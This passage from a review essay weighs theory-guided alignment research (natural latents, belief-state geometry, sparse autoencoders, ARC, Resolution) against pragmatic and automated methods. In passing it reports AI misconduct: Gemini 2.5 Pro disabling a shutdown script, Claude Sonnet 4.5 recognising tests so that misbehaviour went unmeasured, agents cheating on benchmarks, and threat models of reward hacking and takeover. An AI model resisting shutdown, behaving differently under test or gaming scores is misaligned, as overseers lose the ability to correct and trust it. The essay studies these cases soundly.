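Finally, they worried that nearly two years after announcing a project to test the hypothesis, Wentworth had run no major experiments. They thought ordinary interpretability research was already making progress on the same question. Wentworth answered that he was trying to find the right theory quickly, not to produce results that would persuade others, and that it was hard to know whether an experiment measured the right thing before the details were settled. That was a reasonable answer in 2023, but it is weaker now that the definitions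 are precise enough to allow measurement.

### A refuted theorem and a partial repair

The critics had also urged Wentworth to state his claims more precisely so that others could find mistakes. This happened in 2025. In *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)*, Wentworth and Lorell considered a latent that both X₁ and X₂ approximately reveal. They replaced its value with a fresh random draw based on only one of the parts, and claimed to prove that the new latent's redundancy error would be at most nine times the sum of the original errors. They needed this result to show that any latent that is nearly natural under the March definition has a counterpart that is nearly natural under the stricter September definition.

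About six weeks later, Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood found a mistake in the proof and a counterexample to the theorem. In further examples, the new error exceeded the original ones by an arbitrarily large factor, which ruled out a looser bound of the same kind. Wentworth and Lorell had seen similar cases in their numerical search but had attributed them to computing errors. They were soon more than 80 percent confident that the flaw was fatal for "a pretty big chunk" of their theory.

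Less of the theory now seems to be affected. The translation theorem doesn't depend on resampling, and *Stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms* gives an independent proof of its main step. The connection between the two definitions no longer has a proof, but a partly manual search for counterexamples found none. In that search, the error under the stricter definition was always within a factor of two of the error under the other.

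On 31 October 2025, Lorell published a repaired resampling theorem that uses a different measure of error, the Jensen–Shannon divergence. The theorem bounds each of the new latent's errors by five times the sum of the original errors. But this divergence cannot exceed one bit, so the bound is uninformative once the original errors add up to 0.2 bits. Lorell also wanted a better justification for this measure.

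A more serious limitation for alignment is that the translation theorem requires Alice and Bob to agree exactly on their predictions. Wentworth and Lorell found that a small disagreement can lead to very different natural latents. Suppose someone sends a message of a million random bits. Alice is almost certain it will arrive intact, while Bob is almost certain that only noise will arrive, and each gives the other possibility a chance of one in 2⁵⁰. Their predictions differ by about 50 bits in the usual measure, but Alice's natural latent is the entire million-bit message and Bob's is empty.

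This example is extreme, and a single delivery would show which of them was right. But it rules out any general guarantee that the difference between two agents' latents is proportional to the difference between their predictions. This matters because a person and a language model will never make exactly the same predictions. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge the problem in their paper's discussion and say that another version of the theory, based on the shortest programs that reproduce the data, avoids it. But finding the shortest program is impossible in general, so researchers couldn't apply that version directly to a trained network.

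## Comparing the cases: advance predictions and simpler methods

The table scores the work of all five programs on the four tests.

| Case | Measurable in trained networks | Predicted in advance | Better than a baseline | Used in practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local learning coefficient | Yes in small networks, doubtful in Pythia-1B | Weakly | Mixed against Hessian measures | No |
| Susceptibilities and patterning | Yes, up to 9 billion parameters | Yes, in one of two parentheses tests | Unclear, key rivals untested | No, one realistic trial |
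| Bayesian influence functions | Yes | No | Worse than EK-FAC on a language model | No |
| Computation in superposition | In toy networks | Partly | No competing method | No |
| Parameter decomposition | Yes, imperfectly | No | Mixed against transcoders | No |
| Estimating rare outputs (QLD) | Yes, up to four layers | No | Beat importance sampling, mixed against GA-AMLS | No |
| Cumulant propagation | Random networks only | Yes, how error falls with width | Yes, in shallow random networks | No |
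| Mechanistic anomaly detection | No | No | Untested | No |
| Incentive diagrams and MONA | Not a property of the network | Partly | Yes, in small tests | No, though some training resembles it |
| World-model theorems | In agents built with a model | No, probing came first | Level with counting outcomes | No |
| Natural latents | Not yet | No | Untested | No |

No case passes all of the first three tests. Patterning has a real advance prediction, but nobody has tested it against the most obvious alternatives, and cumulant propagation beat its baseline only on untrained networks. Two cases from outside the five programs help show what good scores look like, and so how disappointing these results are. One is an unusually clear advance prediction, and the other is a popular method that researchers tested hard against simpler ones.

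### A fractal predicted from theory

Computational mechanics is a theory of how an observer can best predict a process whose internal state is hidden. It grew out of the study of chaotic systems.

Suppose a machine prints 0, then 1, then a random 0 or 1, and repeats. Someone who starts reading at an unknown point gives each of the three stages a probability of 1/3. If the first digit they see is 1, it was either the fixed 1 or a random digit that happened to be 1. The fixed 1 is twice as likely, so the reader now expects a random digit next with probability 2/3 and the fixed 0 with probability 1/3. If the next digit is also 1, it must be the random one, so the reader knows which stage the machine is at.

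The reader's probabilities for the hidden states are called a belief state. If η is the current belief and T⁽ˣ⁾ is the table of chances that the machine prints x while moving from one hidden state to another, seeing x changes the belief to

η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**)

where **1** is a column of ones, so the denominator makes the new probabilities add up to one.

A belief about which of three hidden states a process is in can be drawn as a point in a triangle, with certainty at the corners. For a process called Mess3, the beliefs an observer can reach form a fractal. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, reasoned that a transformer trained only to predict the next token would have to keep track of these beliefs. They trained a small transformer on Mess3 and recorded its 64 final-layer activations for every input. They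 then used linear regression to find the two-dimensional projection of those activations that best matched the calculated beliefs, and the fractal appeared in it.

A regression with 64 inputs can find patterns that aren't there, so the paper includes several controls. A regression fitted on 20 percent of the data still produced the fractal on the other 80 percent. When the beliefs were shuffled so that each input had the wrong one, the regression put every point near the centre of the triangle. The fractal also emerged gradually over training, so it did not come from the architecture alone.

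These controls do not rule out one simpler explanation. In Mess3, the belief state is a linear function of the next-token probabilities, so anyone who expected the network to represent those probabilities linearly would have predicted the same fractal. The more informative test used a process that outputs two random bits, then 1 if they differ or 0 if they match. Here many different beliefs give the same prediction for the next token but different predictions for later ones. Shai and colleagues found that distances between points in the network's representation matched distances between the true beliefs (R² = 0.95) much better than they matched distances between next-token predictions (R² = 0.31). The network had kept information not needed to predict the next token, as the theory implied.

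The theory does not predict where in the network the beliefs will be, which left some room for adjustment. For Mess3 they were in the final layer, but for the two-bit process the researchers had to combine activations from all the layers. Even so, this is a stronger prediction than any in the table, because the shape follows from an equation and is so unusual that a wrong theory would be very unlikely to produce it by luck.

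### From toy networks to language models

*Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) tested a further prediction about transformers trained on data produced by several independent hidden processes at once. A network could track one joint belief about all the processes or a separate belief about each. Five processes with three states each have 243 joint states, so a joint belief needs 242 dimensions, while five separate beliefs need only 10 in total. The trained transformers tended to represent the beliefs separately, in nearly perpendicular subspaces, even when they had plenty of room.

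The hidden processes in these experiments generated the whole training text, which is very unlike English. Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, had Gemma-2-2B write ordinary text while he nudged its activations along one of eight unrelated directions. The active direction usually stayed the same from one token to the next, and sometimes moved to a neighbour on a ring. A 110-million-parameter transformer trained on this text represented the correct beliefs about the active direction with an R² of 0.49. A control network trained on text where the direction could jump anywhere reached 0.41 on the same documents, so most of the score came from recognising the eight directions, not from knowing how they followed one another. The gap between the two networks probably did come from knowing the ring, because it vanished in the part of each document before the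 first switch, where that knowledge can't help. In the first network, but not the control, the average activations for the eight directions also fitted the true ring order better than any of the other 2,519 possible orders.

Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, tested the prediction on six open language models that had never been trained on these processes. They gave each model 20,000 tokens from a hidden process and looked for the beliefs in its activations. Across 40 processes, the best R² for each combination of model and process ranged from 0.83 to 0.99. Two of the original researchers, Shai and Paul Riechers, worked on this study.

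Those figures overstate the result. For three of the four families of processes, the R² was also surprisingly high when the researchers fed the model sequences with little or no memory. The gap between the two R² values is better evidence, and its size roughly matched what the theory implied for each process. When the researchers replaced the belief in a model's activations with a different one, the model's predictions shifted to match, but inserting a random belief did not have this effect. They did not settle whether the part of the belief that goes beyond the next token affects later predictions.

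For a typical process in each family, a simple rule that looks only at the last three to five tokens predicted the next token about as accurately as the largest Qwen model tested. Balcells and colleagues found more information in the activations than the outputs used, so the rule is probably not the whole explanation. They also chose processes that the models predicted well, so nobody knows how general the result is.

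The evidence is still limited for ordinary text, where nobody knows the hidden states. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) searched a pretrained model for belief-like shapes and called its findings preliminary. One difficulty is that several features can form a triangle just by covering different ranges of one variable, without representing a mixture of beliefs.

Belief-state geometry therefore passes the first two tests clearly in small networks and fairly well in language models. It has not been tried on the other two. None of these studies used it to detect or fix anything a developer would care about.

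### Sparse autoencoders against probes and prompts

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) have almost the opposite record. Researchers hoped that each direction an SAE uses to describe a network's activations would correspond to one feature stored in superposition. They found many features that looked meaningful, but for some time seldom compared SAEs with standard methods.

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods on Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, with 500 concepts for each of four layers. In the detection task, a method had to recognise text containing a concept. Its score was the chance that it ranked a random text with the concept above one without it, so guessing scores 0.5. In the steering task, the method had to make the model include the concept in its answers. An AI judge rated each answer from 0 to 2 on fluency, on following the instruction and on including the concept, and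 combined the ratings so that one bad score pulled down the total.

| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA | Not tested | 0.615 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | Not tested |
| SAE, feature chosen by its published label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE, feature chosen using labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

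The SAE scored poorly on detection mostly because its features were chosen by their automatically written labels, while the probes learned from 144 labelled examples per concept. When Wu and colleagues used the same examples to choose the SAE's features, it scored nearly as well as the probes. So did a method that only counts words, which suggests that the task was too easy to separate good methods from mediocre ones. Choosing features this way didn't improve the SAE's steering, and prompting scored more than five times as high.

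Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested SAEs on detecting harmful requests, including requests disguised with jailbreaks that the detector had not seen in training. They expected SAEs to do well, reasoning that a detector built from a few meaningful features would be less likely to learn accidental patterns than a probe that could use every activation. But detectors built from about 20 SAE features matched the linear probe on familiar data and were distinctly worse on the new jailbreaks, where the probe scored above 0.999. Retraining the SAEs on chat data closed only about half the gap.

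The DeepMind team did find SAEs useful for cleaning the data. One SAE feature responded to question marks, which revealed that all the questions in the training set were harmless. Removing such patterns also helped the linear probe, so the final comparison was slightly unfair to SAEs. However, in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) found similar problems in datasets without using SAEs. They also tested detectors with scarce, unbalanced or mislabelled data, and ordinary logistic regression was better on average in every setting. After these results, the DeepMind team gave SAE research lower priority but kept using SAEs to explore puzzling behaviour.

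*Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) is the most direct reply. It matched SAE features to topic tags that people had put on Stack Exchange posts. On several forums, SAE steering with these labels came close to the LoRA score from AxBench, though prompting still scored higher. This shows that bad labels had lowered SAE scores, but not that SAEs are nearly as good as LoRA, because the LoRA score came from the original AxBench concepts and the SAE score from the best-matched new ones. Prompting also improved with the new labels, so the new labels were probably easier, and LoRA might have improved too.

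Jørgensen and Hansen suggest that prompting can seem an unfair baseline, since developers train models to follow instructions. This isn't a problem for someone who wants to control a model, but it matters more to a researcher testing whether an SAE has found a direction that the model uses.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) also raise doubts about this in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They made artificial activations from known features, and SAEs recovered only 9 percent of those features. According to Shi and colleagues, the same SAEs explained 71 percent of the variance, so good reconstruction is poor evidence that an SAE has found the right features. On real activations, SAEs whose directions stayed random or nearly random scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for normal SAEs. But random directions did markedly worse at controlling a known circuit in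 GPT-2 small, so SAEs do learn something from training.

The superposition hypothesis could be correct even if SAEs are a poor way to use it, because a network may store its features in overlapping directions that SAE training fails to find. Still, a plausible theory and years of work by many researchers did not guarantee a method that could beat a linear probe.

### What makes a comparison fair

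The DeepMind result is convincing partly because Smith and colleagues had released the SAEs, had a stake in their success and spent time improving them before accepting that they had performed worse. Wu and colleagues tuned each method separately, but they also introduced their own steering method, which scored 0.543. That is a reason to welcome a second team's result, though it does not make their numbers wrong. In the table, patterning's comparison with length-only weights is weak because its developers tuned only their own method. VPD may instead have been at a disadvantage because another team ran it.

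Equal compute is hard to define because some methods need a lot of compute at the start and then little for each question. Shi and colleagues report that training one full public collection of SAEs took more than 20 percent of the compute used to train GPT-3. A probe needs new labelled examples for every concept, but in AxBench these cost less than a cent per concept. Examples for 16,000 concepts would cost under $140, so an SAE is not obviously cheaper than probes even when its training cost is spread over many concepts. The SAE's remaining advantage is that nobody has to think of the concepts beforehand. QLD and EK-FAC do need less compute per query when their initial compute is spread over many queries.

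The choice of task can also decide the outcome. AxBench took its concepts from lists of SAE features, which should have favoured SAEs, although the poor labels put them at a disadvantage. DeepMind chose a task that people cared about and on which SAEs seemed to have an edge, so their loss was informative. ARC's random networks and MONA's three environments are reasonable places to start, but the researchers picked conditions that suited their methods. A win on such tasks shows that a method can work, but is much weaker evidence of how often a developer would find it useful.

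Even when a theory-based method wins a fair comparison, the theory may not be responsible, because someone without it might have run the same experiment. Nobody would have searched a transformer for that particular fractal without calculating it first. By contrast, researchers found induction heads and Othello-GPT's board state without the theories now linked to them. In the case of patterning, researchers did use the theory to find strings that worked, but a simpler search might have found them too.

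How firmly a theory implies a prediction also matters. Smith and colleagues expected SAEs to work better on new jailbreaks, but after the experiment they were no longer sure that even a perfect SAE should. Their failed prediction therefore counts against SAEs as a tool more than against the theory of superposition. Computational mechanics more firmly implied that the shuffled and unshuffled fractals would differ, so if they had looked alike, the result would have counted against the theory itself.

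### Why one scale does not fit every case

Some entries in the table are blank or negative because of what the theory is meant to do. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) points out that computational mechanics gives the belief geometry, its dimension and its update rule exactly, which is why claims about representations can be checked with numbers. The appropriate comparison here is with another explanation of the same activations, such as next-token probabilities, and asking for a faster method makes little sense. The theory of natural latents also describes what should be inside a network, so the missing measurement is a much more serious gap than the missing baseline.

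The theorems about superposition set limits on what networks of a given size can compute. They could be correct and important without producing any tool. The natural test is to look for a network that breaks a limit or a trained network that uses the predicted kind of code. Incentive diagrams concern the training objective, so measuring the weights can't test them. The relevant test is to compare agents trained on the repaired objective with agents trained on the original one, and in small experiments those trained on the repaired objective behaved better.

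Patterning, influence functions and QLD are different, because their developers offer them for jobs that other methods already do. For these, the comparison with a baseline should matter most, because a correct derivation doesn't make a method worth using if EK-FAC gets better results.

ARC's estimators fall between these cases. Beating random sampling at estimating ordinary averages is evidence of progress towards estimating failures that sampling would never reveal, but losing to it would not prove that goal impossible. A better test would be to plant a rare failure in a trained network, hide it from the people running the estimator, and give a red team the same amount of compute as the estimator to find it.

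## Arguments over whether theory must come first, can guide, or can be skipped

Theory-guided programs have so far had almost no effect on how companies train models, and researchers disagree about what follows from that.

### The case for theory first

Jeremy Gillen makes the best current case that theory must come first in *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*. He argues that we must fundamentally change how we understand minds before we can build superintelligent systems that help people instead of killing everyone. Engineers in most fields can reason precisely about conditions they have never seen, and design for them. A bridge designer, for example, can calculate what load would break a bridge without breaking one. AI developers can't do this for a system that will go on learning, modify itself and deal with other agents after testing ends. Trial and error can't replace that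 kind of reasoning if nobody can safely stage the most dangerous situations in advance.

None of the five programs has yet overcome a limit that had stopped empirical researchers. There is some evidence that empirical methods have limits. In its assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic wrote that its pre-release auditing had not warned it of misalignment this severe. But none of the five programs had warned of it either, and Anthropic responded by adding tests for the behaviour, including a hacking exercise with no permitted solution.

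Gillen's team includes Abram Demski, Sam Eisenstat, Scott Garrabrant and Kaarel Hänni, who also worked on computation in superposition. Gillen says their work is unlikely to be very useful if superintelligence arrives soon, and he generally ranks delaying or stopping the race above technical safety research. His claim that theory must come first is therefore at least as much an argument for delay as for funding theorists. He is unsure how much AI will speed up the team's work. He worried that Resolution's focus on automation might advance AI capabilities, though he expects it to avoid that, and he doesn't want the team's arrival to count as an endorsement of everything else Resolution does.

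### Resolution's bet on theory as a filter

Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist at the UK AI Security Institute, and Daniel Murfet of Timaeus launched Resolution, first called Sequent, with several colleagues in June 2026. They hope to have 40 to 80 staff within two years and to raise an initial $100 million to $150 million. They describe most of the AI companies' alignment methods as reactive, because they work but give little insight into when they will fail. They want reasons to believe, before anyone trains a superintelligence, that good behaviour in tests will carry over to situations nobody can test.

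One possible reason is a better scientific understanding of deep learning. Another is an asymptotic guarantee, a proof that a training procedure makes unsafe behaviour as rare as required, given enough training and data. Resolution hopes to prove such guarantees under simplifying assumptions, for procedures such as debate (in which AI systems argue against each other before a judge), and then bring real training closer to those assumptions. It doesn't expect to prove them for neural networks.

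The founders know of no approach that is highly likely to succeed alone, so they plan to pursue several. Ten independent approaches with a 5 percent chance each would give a 40 percent chance of at least one success. If all ten depend on the same unsolved problem, the chance could be close to 5 percent. Some of the approaches seem related, because ARC's estimators and the models of superposition both ran into difficulty when researchers moved from random or toy networks to large trained ones. Resolution hopes that its researchers will fill gaps in one another's work. For example, learning theorists might work out whether training can reach the safe outcomes that game theorists identify for debate.

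On automation, the founders argue that AI agents can already run experiments and do high-level mathematics but lack the judgement of the best human researchers, so someone has to catch their mistakes. Theory gives researchers a second check. Suppose agents propose 1,000 training methods, and only 10 would remain safe outside the tests. If all 10 pass the experiments, along with a tenth of the 990 bad ones, only 10 of the 109 survivors are good. A theoretical check with the same error rate but independent errors would leave about 10 good methods and 10 bad ones. If it made the same mistakes as the experiments, it would remove none of the remaining bad methods.

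Nobody has measured how often a theoretical check of this kind is wrong. Resolution says a proof is worth a thousand experiments. But Wentworth and Lorell trusted a flawed proof over their own numerical results, which contradicted it, and the first design for circuits in superposition rested on a mistaken calculation. Resolution accepts that its proofs will be about simplified models and that experiments will still be needed to check them.

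It also admits that no theoretical alignment nonprofit has yet affected how deep learning works at frontier scale. It says this is partly because small organisations can't afford the engineering. That may be true, but more money would not have solved every problem, since patterning used far more compute than a rival method without clearly beating it.

### Christiano's case for a backup

Christiano's argument in *Returning to ARC* requires only a substantial chance that current methods will break down, and he puts that chance at 20 to 30 percent. He divides most alignment research into shaping how models generalise, preventing harmful actions, and detecting misalignment. He thinks methods within each group could fail together. If capable models learn to do whatever training rewards regardless of the details of training, adjusting those details won't help. Monitoring will fail once people can't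 recognise a harmful action even when someone points it out. Detection may reveal misalignment without providing a way to fix it.

Developers could respond by slowing down, but Christiano expects this to buy months or years, not decades. Immediate threats would take up most people's attention, and AI systems might still produce conceptual research that looks good but isn't. He therefore wants some researchers to look for a new method now. He doubts that watching current methods fail will suggest one, because a model that hacks a company to earn reward may differ only in capability from one that tries to take over a government. Even so, he thinks most alignment work should aim at scientific understanding, with a small share for fundamentally new methods.

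One commenter objected that current methods don't align even today's models, so it makes little sense to ask whether they will scale. Christiano replied that by "break down" he means developers could no longer get competitive work out of an AI without it taking over. He also thinks developers could push existing methods much harder. He acknowledges that this is one of the main arguments against a project like ARC. If the existing methods would work when applied well, a researcher might reduce the risk more by helping to apply them.

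Another commenter argued that alignment is a relation between a model, the people it serves and their circumstances. The same action can be helpful in one setting and manipulative in another, so a complete explanation of the model's computation wouldn't show which parts matter. Christiano's replies to other commenters answer some of this. ARC's estimator would never report that a model is "trying" to take over, but its estimate of the chance that an investigation would find something horribly wrong should jump when the model starts trying. This would cover only harms people could recognise afterwards, and Christiano says he has just a partial answer for takeovers they would never notice.

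Another worry was misuse, since a compact explanation of how a model performs a task might help developers build more efficient models. The backup argument is a good reason to fund some theory, but funders can't use it to choose which theory.

### The pragmatic alternative

Google DeepMind's interpretability team has moved in the opposite direction and given up trying to reverse-engineer whole networks, as Nanda (2025) described in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommends choosing a goal that matters for safety, finding a measurable task that stands in for it, and trying the simplest methods first. Researchers may follow their curiosity for a limited period, ideally about two weeks, but should then test what they found on an objective task.

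The main example is from Anthropic, where the rate of misbehaviour measured by existing alignment tests fell to zero for Claude Sonnet 4.5, partly because the model had become good at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted a direction in the model's activations associated with being tested, the rate rose to about 8 percent. They got the best direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better despite years of investment.

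In another case, DeepMind's team investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down. They read the model's written reasoning and found confusion about whether to finish the task or allow the shutdown. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority, the model always complied. The team did not need a theory or access to the model's activations to do this.

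DeepMind would welcome a complex method from singular learning theory if it demonstrably worked on an important task. But the team holds work on toy models and tiny language models to a higher standard, because the quirks of these models may not carry over to frontier systems. Much of the best evidence for the five programs comes from toy models and tiny language models.

*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, written by a researcher at OpenAI in a personal capacity, defends the goal of fully understanding networks. It compares behavioural experiments to debugging by printing a few values at a time, and interpretability to using a proper debugger, which can reveal several mistaken assumptions at once. It also argues that understanding why an alignment method works should help researchers predict when it will stop working. The post names singular learning theory and computational mechanics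 as promising directions.

Its main evidence is progress on circuits. In 2022, researchers explained a simple behaviour of GPT-2 small with more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels. The OpenAI team can now explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about six channels and neurons, but the comparison isn't direct because the team trains new, sparse models to be easier to understand. One commenter replied that no person could keep all the detail of a large network in mind, and that settling for more reliable answers to particular questions would make the approach pragmatic after all.

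Richard Ngo objected more broadly to DeepMind's position, arguing that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their discoveries would change the world, and that demanding a path to impact steers researchers away from such discoveries. Rohin Shah answered that most progress comes from smaller steps. He listed MONA among the methods that could prevent a catastrophe, though people might not know in advance that they would. Ngo's examples also leave out the many curious researchers whose ideas led nowhere.

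ARC's work on cumulant propagation partly supports both positions. A strict two-week limit would have ended the work too early, but ARC would probably have benefited if it had sooner adopted the objective target of beating random sampling.

### What cheap experiments do to the value of theory

AI agents can now do some of the empirical work. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues) reported that agents outperformed people at finding ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) then tested agents on ten problems, including deception, sycophancy and jailbreaks.

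For each problem, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 read the literature, proposed training methods and shared their results for up to 48 hours. Each method could use about 30 minutes of training on one chip. The agents could not copy answers from a stronger model, and Chen and colleagues rejected methods that clearly reduced general ability. The score was the geometric mean of the improvements on three to five benchmarks, so a method had to improve every benchmark to score above zero.

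Anthropic reports that the agents closed between 26 and 96 percent of the gap to a perfect score. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had never seen and on larger models. On deception, the agents closed 85 percent of the gap, compared with 20 percent for the average proposal from six human researchers. This comparison favors the agents because they could test and revise about 150 methods, while the people submitted ideas without testing them. The agents' best method was only 20 percent better than the best human one.

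Picking the best of many noisy scores also exaggerates success. If 150 equally good methods each had a typical random error of 3 points, the highest score would be about 8 points too high on average. Chen and colleagues caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and in 26 of those the agent had resubmitted the same method for another chance at a high score.

For problems like these, theory is less valuable as a way to rule out methods because testing them takes little compute. Training 150 candidate methods takes about 75 chip-hours, so a theory that eliminated half of them would save fewer than 40. Calculating the susceptibilities for the reward-model experiment took about 2,000 chip-hours, more than 25 times the compute needed to train all 150. The models and tasks were different, but theorists can't justify a calculation that large by the small experiments it avoids.

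Chen and colleagues warn, however, that agents have no good benchmark to optimise against if a failure is new or very rare, and that progress will slow if a failure appears only after days of work. They suggest developing estimates of rare risks that agents could then try to reduce, which is close to ARC's original aim. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Irving and three colleagues add that people may fail to notice agents' mistakes on tasks that are hard to judge. This problem gets worse when experiments are easy to run, because people have a larger number of plausible results to check. In these cases, theory would be most valuable for deciding what to measure and which results to trust.

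### What would the researchers have found without the theory?

A useful result supports the claim that theory can guide research only if the same people would not have found it, or something better, without the theory. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* gives several examples of understanding that led to better models. Discovering induction heads helped researchers design better state space models, an alternative to transformers. But researchers found induction heads by examining networks, and someone trying many designs might have reached similar improvements without knowing about induction heads.

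The right comparison also depends on what each researcher would otherwise have done. Murfet gave up a tenured post in pure mathematics to apply singular learning theory to alignment. Without the theory, he might have stayed in mathematics rather than run alignment experiments, so his theory work may have taken little time from other alignment research. An experienced machine-learning engineer who joins the same project could have done other alignment work, so more of that research is lost.

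Chen and colleagues ran one of the few controlled comparisons that bear on this question. They started 30 runs from ideas supplied by experienced researchers and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30. Both groups did about equally well, which suggests that a human's choice of starting point matters little when agents can test ideas quickly. Human insight may still be necessary, because the agents in both groups read the same published research. On jailbreaks, for example, the agents used an earlier discovery that a single direction in a model's activations controls whether it refuses a request.

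Researchers could use the same design to test the claim that theory can guide research. Half the runs would get a method from one of the five programs, such as patterning, and the other half a standard data-selection method. Both halves would get equal compute, counting any used for theoretical calculations. A harder problem without a ready-made benchmark would be a better test than sycophancy, as long as the researchers kept a hidden way to score the results. The control runs would not be entirely free of theory, since the agents were probably trained on many of the relevant papers. But if the runs with patterning did no better, it would be hard to argue that the theory had guided them to anything useful.
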